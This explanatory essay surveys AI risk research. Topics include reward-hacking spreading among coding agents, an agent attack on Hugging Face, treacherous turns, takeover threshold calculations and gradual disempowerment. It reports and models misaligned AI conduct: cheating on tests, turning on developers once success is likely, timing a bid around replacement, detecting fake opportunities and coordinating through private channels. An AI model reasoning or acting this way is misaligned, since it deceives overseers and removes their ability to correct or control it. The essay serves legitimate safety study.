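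A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating more, if it came early enough. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

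For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they did post warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated.

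### Counting who copied whom

Vaid's experiments show that agents pick up cheating from one another, but they don't give a reproduction number. The 44% is the share of exposed agents that cheated, whereas a reproduction number is how many new cheaters each cheater causes. If each cheater had six neighbours who were exposed to no other cheater, 44% would mean about 2.6 new cheaters for each existing one, and cheating would grow. If each of those neighbours were exposed to three cheaters, the figure would be only about 0.9, and cheating would decline.

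Some agents cheated for reasons other than copying. Excluding the planted agents, each network had 191 agents free to choose, so the 11% who cheated in the first round were about 21 agents. The planted cheater had six neighbours, so at least 15 of those 21 can't have copied it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated when the only teammates they saw were six honest ones who failed the faulty test. That effect alone could explain the 11%. The later rise to 30% is better evidence of contagion, but the 30% includes agents who kept cheating as well as new cheaters.

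To measure the reproduction number, researchers could run pairs of networks that are identical except that the planted agent cheats in one and is honest in the other. They would count the extra cheaters among the planted agent's neighbours, then the extra agents those neighbours lead to cheat, and stop before cheaters began to share many neighbours. If 100 pairs gave 90 extra cheaters in the first step and 108 in the second, the reproduction number would be 108/90 = 1.2. The second step is needed because the planted agent cheats in every round whatever happens, and an ordinary agent might not.

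It is harder to tell whether bad behaviour spread from agent to agent in real incidents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises an investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. A few agents may have recruited the rest, but Wu and colleagues point out that the agents could also have found the board independently or through something their tasks had in common. The number of participants isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a record of what each agent had read before it joined would help.

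### When adding agents crosses the threshold

Wu and colleagues give a simple condition for bad behaviour to spread through a network:

R = dq

R is d times q, where d is the number of other agents that receive a misbehaving agent's work before it stops or someone isolates it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour and can pass it on. A large outbreak is possible only if R is above one. With six contacts, q has to exceed one in six, or about 17%. In a fixed network q usually has to be a little higher, because one of an agent's six contacts is the one it copied. That leaves five to pass the behaviour to, so q has to exceed 20%.

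How an agent behaves when working alone reveals little about q. Wu and colleagues tested four models on 20 simulated jobs and found harmful actions in 0–5% of normal runs. When the same models took over a job in which another AI had already started a harmful action, and the prompt told them only to continue, they carried out the action in 40–95% of cases. The researchers note that these figures don't determine R, which also depends on contacts and recovery, and those depend on how a company deploys its agents.

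Suppose each agent in a team reads everyone else's work, and each exposure has a 5% chance of spreading a cheat. In a team of 11, a cheater reaches ten others and passes the cheat to an average of 0.5 of them, so R is 0.5 and the average outbreak involves about two agents. In a team of 21, R is one, the threshold above which a cheat can spread widely. In a team of 41, R is two, and an outbreak that takes off will involve roughly 80% of the agents, even though no individual agent is worse than before. A company could test each agent alone, then test a team of ten, and find only a few isolated cheats before deploying a team of forty that is well above the threshold.

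Adding agents doesn't always raise R. If each agent reads the work of only six others, a network of 10,000 has the same d as a network of 256. And an agent that has to read forty teammates' work may read each one's less carefully, which lowers q. But a larger group still has more chances to produce the first cheat. If an agent invents a cheat once in every 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one cheat is about 1% in 100 tasks and 63% in 10,000.

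The pattern of contacts matters as well as their number. Suppose nine in ten agents have two contacts, and one in ten is a coordinator with twenty. Based on the average of 3.8 contacts, a cheat would spread only if q exceeded 26%. But coordinators are more likely to encounter a cheat and then pass it to many others, so the threshold in a randomly connected network is just under 10%. Cheating spreads less easily when an agent's contacts also know one another, because several cheaters then expose the same agents. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when neighbours shared neighbours, but the experiment was too small to establish whether this difference was real.

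Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found a similar bottleneck in the spread of ideas. They gave one agent in a team of six a belief and the urge to spread it. The belief often spread when that agent could message the whole team, but usually didn't when the agent could message only one teammate, who then had to persuade the others. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. The researchers called the risk real but currently limited.

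Resistant agents limit spread as immune people do, so a company could also mix models. If R is two when every agent is susceptible, replacing more than half of them at random with agents that never copy a cheat brings R below one. Going by Vaid's results, Claude Opus 5.5 would be such an agent. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that agents running on small open models could induce cheating in agents running on stronger commercial models. According to Vaid, they also found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model that resists in one setting may therefore not resist in another, so the company would have to test the mixture on the work the agents will do.

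## The point at which an AI could win by turning on its developers

Tests on realistic work show how an agent behaves when misbehaving wouldn't benefit it. An agent that cooperates only because it would lose a fight with its developers may pass the same tests as a loyal one, then behave differently once it is strong enough to win.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a period in which smarter driverless cars crash less and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sealed environment, find that it becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, and let it out. But the AI cooperated because doing so served its goals while it was weak, and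 once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation".

Bostrom adds that the turn could take other forms. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that they would trust the successor more. An AI also need not plan treachery from the start. One whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may at first have no better method than being helpful and earning money, but later work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

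Resistance fails once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the strength required depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the winner has to survive later attacks.

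In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers have to align an AI on the "first critical try", the first time they run one capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into the periods Before and After some AI or group of AIs can kill everyone. Developers can learn from their failures only Before, because nobody survives a failure After. All the testing therefore happens Before, on systems that see no realistic chance of taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would be a safe dictator of the country by making him mock dictator of a town, where he knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

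### Why conduct can jump when ability doesn't

A treacherous turn doesn't require a jump in ability. Suppose an AI's goals conflict with those of its developers, and it has two options. Cooperation is worth c to it. A bid for power is worth W if it succeeds and −L if it fails, and it succeeds with probability p. On average the bid is worth pW − (1 − p)L, which exceeds c when

p > (c + L)/(W + L).

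If c = 10, W = 100 and L = 50, the threshold is 60/150, or 40%.

| Chance of success | Average value of a bid | Value of cooperation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | 10 | Cooperate |
| 39% | 8.5 | 10 | Cooperate |
| 41% | 11.5 | 10 | Bid for power |
| 60% | 40 | 10 | Bid for power |

Between 39% and 41% the AI becomes only slightly more capable, but its conduct changes from full cooperation to an attempted takeover.

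The threshold depends on how much the AI values each outcome. If it gets more of what it wants by cooperating, so that c = 40, the threshold rises to 60%. If failure is worth −200 to it instead of −50, the threshold is 70%. If success is worth 1,000, the threshold falls to about 6%. If the AI expects its developers to retrain it tomorrow whatever it does, and minds that as much as failing, it has nothing to lose by trying, so any chance of success is enough.

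In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives the human example that lending someone $10 can't show whether they are safe with $1 billion. Suppose getting caught would cost a dishonest trustee $100,000. Without any change in the trustee's character, stealing $10 pays only if the chance of getting away with it is above 99.99%, while stealing $1 billion pays at any chance above 0.01%.

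### What the calculation assumes

The AI must have lasting goals that conflict with its developers', weigh its options in roughly this way, and have a real opportunity that it recognises. Each of these conditions might not be met.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, doubts that useful systems will calculate like this. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would keep the house tidy without looking for surprising new ways to do so. An AI that runs a business might similarly forecast and plan as a good manager does, and never consider a coup because managers don't behave that way. An AI would also need long-term goals to have a reason to seek power, since a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason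 to spend the time gathering resources. The robot is a poor model for agents that work for days on open-ended problems, but even those agents could plan well without wanting power.

Others object that the argument makes good behaviour worthless as evidence. The legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism, the view that people can't conclude from apparently pointless suffering that God has no good reason for it. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of loyalty the better a treacherous AI would be at hiding. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be loyal or treacherous. If a treacherous AI would never slip up, a thousand clean tests leave the odds unchanged. If it would have a 10% chance of slipping up in each test, 20 clean tests reduce the chance that the AI is treacherous to about 11%.

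Someone with a decisive advantage may also decline to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which is based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. John von Neumann advocated a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too at times, but the US never started one. States fear losing what they have, their factions disagree, and a first strike would have killed a huge number of people and been a grave moral wrong.

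The formula can represent this caution. If a state values its own territory at 100 and a second territory of the same size at only 10, risking the first to gain the second is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 91%. If it values both equally, the threshold is 50%. Bostrom thinks an AI could lack the restraints that held the US back, because it might value every extra resource equally, have no internal factions and find a way to win with little sacrifice. But caution in an AI is only partly reassuring, since an AI that waits for a 91% chance will usually succeed when it tries.

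### Early attempts, patience and traps

Carlsmith (2024) writes in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that there may be no definite moment at which an AI gains a decisive advantage. Each new model might be more likely than the last to succeed in turning on its developers. Some models might therefore try too early and fail, which would warn everyone else.

Whether failed attempts come before a successful one depends on how much the AIs differ. Suppose six AIs have thresholds of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and each turns on its developers as soon as its chance of winning reaches its threshold. The first attempt has a 90% chance of failing, and there is about a 50% chance that the first three all fail. But if all six are copies of one model with a threshold of 40%, the first attempt has a 40% chance of success. Failed attempts also help only if people recognise them as attempts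 by an AI to turn on its developers.

An AI whose chances of success are improving may wait even after it has passed its threshold. With the original values, an attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth 25, and one with a 90% chance is worth 85. An AI that expects its chance to rise from 50% to 90% within a year should wait, unless it thinks the risk of being replaced first is above 44% (counting replacement as a loss of 50). Companies that frequently replace their models therefore give such an AI a reason to act early, when it is more likely to fail. That reason disappears if the AI expects its successor to share its goals.

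Developers can also set traps by giving an AI fake opportunities to turn on them. If an AI would have an 80% chance of success with a real opportunity, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the opportunity is fake, it would estimate its overall chance at 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could train a weaker AI not to take fake opportunities, but object that this would have worked only on an AI "dumb enough to be fooled", which differs from one that has built a real weapon or escape route and understands it in detail.

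### Several AIs

An AI may need others to join in. If it would succeed 80% of the time with their help and never without it, it reaches the 40% threshold only if it thinks they are at least 50% likely to help. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations:

- One AI could take over by itself.
- A group of AIs could take over by coordinating, and is able to coordinate.
- AIs that don't coordinate could still disempower humanity if enough of them sought power within a short time.
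- The same could happen over a longer period, if people failed to correct each case before the next.

Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let any single AI become able to take over alone. It is harder to keep a group of AIs from gaining that ability together, because the best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent AI. The more AIs guard one another, the more power they have as a group. Denying them private communication channels might stop them from coordinating, at least while they are only somewhat more capable than people.

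Several AIs could still turn on their developers at the same time for the same reason. A war or natural disaster could improve every AI's chances at once. One AI's open rebellion could do the same, by weakening human defences or persuading the others that they would be joining the winning side. If escapes are six months apart, people have more time to deal with the first before the second begins.

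Some proposals would have AIs police one another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a scheme also has to work the first time. They are right, but it can still be much safer than relying on one AI if a takeover would require several AIs to turn at once. If a takeover needs five AIs that decide independently, and each has a 50% chance of joining, all five join about 3% of the time. If the five are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 50%.

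### What weaker systems can teach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepts that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from earlier failures. He thinks they can study how weak AIs deceive their trainers, and that AI will greatly speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also doesn't expect AIs to hide their full abilities for long, because training favours systems that do impressive things. He still thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

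A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* gave a strong reply to Kulveit, who also expects clumsy deception to come before skilled deception. The commenter argued that even if ability rises smoothly, there is some level at which an AI can kill everyone and some level at which it can help people prevent that. If AI reaches the dangerous level first, intermediate systems are of little use. The commenter thought this might happen because defenders would have to block many routes at once, including plagues, attacks on power grids and tricks that start a nuclear war. Armies would hesitate to give even a friendly AI access to their nuclear systems, but a hostile AI would try to get in without permission. Kulveit wants to keep the world on a path where no single AI is ever able to kill everyone.

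The same commenter observed that two almost equally capable models can be in very different positions. If today's model could take over and yesterday's could not, today's model faces a choice that nobody has seen a model make.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky argues that gradual change doesn't guarantee a second chance. German battalions crossed into France one after another in 1940, but France couldn't rebuild its Maginot Line between the first and the last. NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer just before it was due to enter orbit, although its engineers had experience from earlier probes and knew all the relevant physics. The most likely cause is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth could have fully reproduced.

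Critics reply that the analogies show such problems can be hard, but not how hard this one is. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay described the dispute as being about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. One noted that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticizes the book for describing accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never the successes. Carlsmith mentions the Moon landing, which succeeded on the first try because engineers had learned enough from safer missions.

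The switching calculation partly supports both sides. Developers can't learn what an AI will do above its threshold by watching it below that threshold. But they can use weaker systems to find out whether training produces lasting goals, whether models weigh their chances of success, and how often models unintentionally reveal their intentions. They can't yet tell whether the answers will hold for a much more capable model.

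Christiano and Yudkowsky had already argued about whether progress would be gradual in late 2021. Christiano expected well-funded fields to advance smoothly, because competitors find the small improvements first. Yudkowsky expected sharp gains, partly because of how primates evolved. In the transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky called one finding in October an iota of evidence for Christiano. Two weeks later, he thought that reports of EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if true. According to a comment on Kulveit's essay, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curves afterwards, but not that those curves will be the ones that matter most or that anyone can pick them out beforehand. This makes the disagreement hard to settle in advance.

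Much of the older case for AI risk assumed a jump in capability, often through an intelligence explosion. Without one, a single AI would find it hard to overpower all the others, and developers would probably catch some AIs that lie badly before they encountered one that lies well. Several later arguments don't need a jump. A group of AIs can win even if none is far ahead, people can lose influence gradually, and criminals or governments can misuse AI at any rate of progress.

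### Jumps in the history of technology

Counting jumps in other technologies is one way to judge how likely a jump in AI is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came. If a record stands at 600 and usually rises by two a year, a rise to 800 equals 100 years of progress. If that rise takes only five years, it comes 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

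AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps across 20 of them, caused by 63 events. Of these jumps, 39 were large. Many of the trends were too irregular before the jump for it to mean much, and only ten events caused a large jump that clearly broke from the past. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are closer to an upper limit than an average. A follow-up, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and gives a guess that about four would count as large and clear. AI Impacts found no substantial jump in chess program ratings between 1984 and 2018.

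The ten events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how smooth progress produced another of them. Aeroplanes were getting steadily faster, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the record for crossing the ocean jumped by more than 300 years of progress. Grace thinks people could have used trends in rocket speed to predict a later jump of this kind, which came when missiles gained the range to cross an ocean.

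An AI's chance of winning against its developers could jump in the same way. It might be excellent at hacking and persuasion for years but unable to survive without its developers' computers. Once it could run its own computers, all its other abilities would immediately add to its chance of winning. Developers who want a warning should therefore track each of these abilities separately.

### From a small lead to total victory

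Some contests turn a small advantage into a complete one. In a model of battle by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. If armies of 1,000 and 900 equally good soldiers fight to the finish, the larger wins with

√(1,000² − 900²) ≈ 436

soldiers left, and the smaller has none. A lead of 11% becomes total because the stronger side's advantage grows as the battle goes on. But if 500 allies join the smaller army before the battle, it wins with about 980 soldiers left. Nor does the lead become total if the weaker side can retreat, hide or threaten a retaliation that the stronger side won't risk.

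In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed whether one AI project could dominate the world. A participant pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war.

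Christiano doubted that a project could win by outproducing everyone else. Even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would account for only a modest share of world output, and at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant answered that an AI could steal what it needed or take control of the armies. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize the AI company's assets than the reverse, unless its abilities rose quickly and took them by surprise. He also saw a danger if the relative value of resources suddenly changed. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research ability became worth more than everything else.

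## Small harms that add up to collapse or to a point of no return

AI could also cause a catastrophe without any AI turning on its developers. Some writers think harms people already complain about, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, could weaken society until it collapses, or until people can no longer take back control of it. They often call this a tipping point.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

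*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause, such as a superintelligence seizing power. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many smaller disruptions, which wear down society's ability to recover until one more event causes a permanent collapse.

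Her example, MISTER, is set in 2040. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made it hard to agree on basic facts, and hackers use household devices to attack national infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust hinders any coordinated response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

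No single harm in this story would end civilisation, but each makes the others worse. For example, people cope less well with a blackout if they don't trust official instructions, and with a market crash if their jobs are insecure.

Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack the tipping point, but it is more like a storm that hits an already fragile lake. The threshold would be the level of fragility at which a shock of that size does permanent damage. She leaves the values of such thresholds and dynamic models of the feedbacks to later work. Thresholds also do not distinguish her two types of risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) associates critical thresholds with decisive failures, in which connected systems collapse faster than people can respond.

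One objection is that when civilisations collapsed in the past, humanity survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic shows only that a shock can spread worldwide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that severe disruption alone does not establish extinction or a permanent loss of civilisation. The MISTER story would need a further reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

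### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a slower process that they call gradual disempowerment, which requires no plot by humans or AI. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that left its members unable to work would not last. If AI does all these jobs better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to replace people, even if their leaders would rather not. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and by then AI may produce most of what those citizens read and watch.

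Suppose a government spends $10,000 a year on a citizen's education and health, and collects $15,000 in tax on the resulting wages. If AI halves those wages and the tax on them, the government collects only $7,500. A government that cared only about money would stop spending once the tax fell below $10,000.

This is a switch in an agent's choice, and it would reverse if wages recovered. The change would be permanent only if people also lost the means of reversing it. Kulveit and colleagues think they would, because economic, cultural and political influence support one another. If nobody needs people's work, they can't strike, which makes it harder for them to defend their votes, and without votes they find it harder to get a share of the income from AI.

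Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its people have benefited greatly. Equatorial Guinea found oil under a dictatorship, and most of its people remain poor. A system with two stable outcomes could produce this pattern, but the countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence of one.

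### How much feedback a tipping point needs

Both papers describe feedback loops that reinforce harm. Kasirzadeh suggests that surveillance provokes resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance, and that automation enriches those who can already afford to adapt to it. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise the loop between economic and political influence. Neither paper gives an equation, a measured strength or a critical value for the loops it describes.

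As with lakes, feedback can make a harm worse without creating a tipping point. If each loss of political influence caused a further loss half as large (a gain of 0.5), an initial 10% loss would grow only to 20%. Two stable states are possible only if the gain exceeds one somewhere between them.

To see what this would mean for AI, suppose companies are deciding whether to let AI replace their managers, and are more likely to do so if their rivals have. Let x be the share of companies that have done it, with

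x/(1 − x) = A e^(κ(x − 0.5)).

A is the appeal of AI managers when half of all companies use them, and κ is the strength of the pressure from rivals. This loop's gain is κx(1 − x), which is at most κ/4, so a tipping point requires κ to be above 4.

With κ = 2 and A = 1, half of the companies use AI managers. If AI improves and A rises to 1.5, the share rises smoothly to 68%. With κ = 6 and A = 1, the share can settle at either 7% or 93%. If it starts at 7% and A rises, the share climbs slowly to 21%, then jumps to 96% when A passes 1.51. It drops back only if A falls below 0.66, which means AI managers would have to become much less attractive than they were at the start.

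*Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) finds the same critical value of 4 in a model of wealthy people who leave a country because others have left. Below that value, the model cannot have two stable states, however strong the other reasons for leaving are.

Researchers could try to measure κ for AI. At the critical value, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of rivals using AI managers would raise a company's odds of using them by about half. Researchers would have to rule out common causes, such as a price cut that attracted every company at once. They could also check whether companies went back to human managers when AI became more expensive. For harm within a single organisation, *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) multiplies the strength of social influence by a measure of how many people are on the verge of joining in. If the product is above one, an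 organisation free of the harmful behaviour is unstable.

#### A model of lost skills

A more detailed model deals with the loss of human skills. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people learn by practising, forget what they don't practise, and hand over more work as AI becomes better at it than they are. If H is human skill and D is the share of work handed to AI, then

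dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. A second equation describes how D grows. The model has two stable states, one where people keep all their skills and delegate nothing, and one where they have lost their skills and delegate everything.

The simulations rate AI's ability on a scale where 1 is expert human level. People's average skill stays above 0.80 while AI's ability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 at an ability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues call 0.85 a critical threshold, but they chose it because the simulated curve is steepest there. In the equations, the skilled state becomes unstable only when AI's ability reaches 1. Below that, random fluctuations push some simulated people into dependency, and the average changes steeply but smoothly. By the researchers' scoring, GPT-4 had already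 reached 0.86 in March 2023.

They also describe the loss of skill as practically irreversible, but their equation doesn't support this. If people stopped delegating altogether, going from no skill to half would take only about 1.6 times as long as going from half to 95%. The harder problem would be getting people to stop delegating while the AI is still available.

Some measurements support the model. Park and colleagues cite a study in which doctors used AI to help with colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they then worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 21% lower than before. This shows that people can lose skills by relying on AI. To show that there are two stable states, researchers would also have to take the AI away for long enough to see whether the skills came back.

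### Resistance and the time to respond

In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that reinforces harm. People threatened by new machines have often fought back, as the Luddites did in 1811–12 and Hollywood's writers did in their 2023 strike. Jedlička thinks AI could divide society into those who depend on it and those who oppose it, and that fear of an AI breakthrough could change how AI develops before the breakthrough happens.

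Resistance could remove a tipping point altogether. If a loop has a gain of 1.2 and public opposition reduces it by 0.4, the gain falls below 1, to 0.8. But Jedlička overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh mentions negative feedback, which she expects to weaken as damage builds up, and in her surveillance example resistance makes things worse. By Jedlička's own account, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could prevent a revolution. So they disagree about whether resistance would slow the process or speed it up, and nobody has measured that either.

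Forethought's Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies and the computers, and AI can invest their money for them. Governments can tax whatever AI earns. Davidson accepts that this could leave most people powerless while a small elite controls everything. But he doesn't see how the elite would also lose power if its AIs were aligned, since the AIs could warn it of the danger and help it coordinate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond.

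Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can come to own things on paper without controlling them. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. AIs that work for a government might likewise serve the institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Kulveit also argued that consumers' money won't protect human culture, because culture shapes what consumers want. A co-author added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI takes over.

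Another co-author, David Duvenaud, had made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, using English aristocrats who owned all the land but missed out on most of the wealth created by the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave up power partly because they knew this. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a series of violent takeovers, after which the remaining kings surrendered, than a quiet loss of power.

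Davidson suggests that alignment may have a threshold. AIs that are aligned well enough could help to align their successors even better, while badly aligned ones would make little progress, so an intermediate level of alignment might not last. Alignment would have two stable states if the gain were high enough, but Davidson gives no figure for it.

He is right that it is easier to explain how most people would lose power than how everyone would. But that is little comfort to anyone outside the elite, and people may find it hard to use the extra time if they lose influence before they agree there is a problem.

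### The dispute over climate tipping points

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about tipping points, with much better models. One of their main examples is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. Meltwater dilutes this water, making it less likely to sink. The current then slows and brings less salt, which weakens it further. Scientists can put this feedback into equations, simulate it and compare the results with ocean measurements.

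*'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the physical examples of tipping points don't form a single category. Ice sheet loss is self-amplifying and irreversible but takes far longer than a human lifetime. Summer sea ice in the Arctic seems to shrink in proportion to the warming and could return if the planet cooled. One review put the threshold for collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) anywhere between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. In some models, the AMOC collapses in one run but not in another with identical greenhouse gas emissions, so no single level of warming marks the boundary.

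Kopp and colleagues' criticism of the term "tipping point" is stronger when researchers apply it to society. Researchers now describe tipping points in migration, political polarisation, electric cars and food waste. Social scientists first used the idea to explain why white residents left American neighbourhoods once the non-white population passed a certain level, but later evidence has cast doubt even on that explanation. Kopp and colleagues think that calling a social change a tipping point makes it seem inevitable and hides its long history, and that such uncertain thresholds are of little use for setting climate targets. Kopp told the news site Grist that the emphasis on tipping points might have made sense 20 years ago, when the effects of climate change were less obvious.

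*Tipping into Confusion*, a short comment on the paper, treats "tipping point" as shorthand for complicated dynamics in which feedbacks change. Other work answers some of the objections. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) reports that one widely used definition allows gradual change, which would cover ice sheets. It also separates tipping points by cause: a stable state may disappear, random fluctuations may push a system out of a state that still exists, or conditions may change too fast for the system to keep up. Random fluctuations would explain why the AMOC collapses in only some of the simulations. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the system's stable state disappears or becomes unstable, and cites savanna and forest as a well-known pair of alternative states.

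These distinctions could make the AI claims more precise. Kasirzadeh's cyberattack would be a random shock to a society that could otherwise carry on. If institutions could adapt to AI over fifty years but not over five, the threshold for gradual disempowerment might be a speed of change rather than a particular level of AI ability.

| Claim | Main feedback | Equation | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
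| Collapse of the AMOC | A weaker current brings less salt, which weakens it further | Yes | 1.4–8.0°C of warming, with low confidence |
| Loss of human skills (Park and colleagues) | People who lose skills delegate more and practise less | Yes | AI ability of about 0.85, at the steepest point of a simulation |
| Accumulative collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next | No | None |
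| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Economic and political losses reinforce each other | No | None |

### Outcomes that nobody can undo

Extinction is permanent because nobody is left to reverse it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

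In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million deaths. But those 80 million people, about the population of Germany, could rebuild if they survived. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for about another billion years, so extinction could prevent nearly all of human history. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born can reject Parfit's ranking, but the two wars would still differ in kind because humanity could recover from only one.

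The chance of extinction can nevertheless rise smoothly with the severity of a disaster, without any threshold in the damage. Suppose a disaster leaves isolated groups of survivors, each with an independent 5% chance of lasting, and that more severe disasters leave fewer groups. The chance that at least one group lasts is 99.4% with 100 groups, 40% with ten, and 5% with one.

Nor does the risk have to rise. If the chance of extinction is h every year, the chance that it happens within T years is

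1 − (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly risk | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
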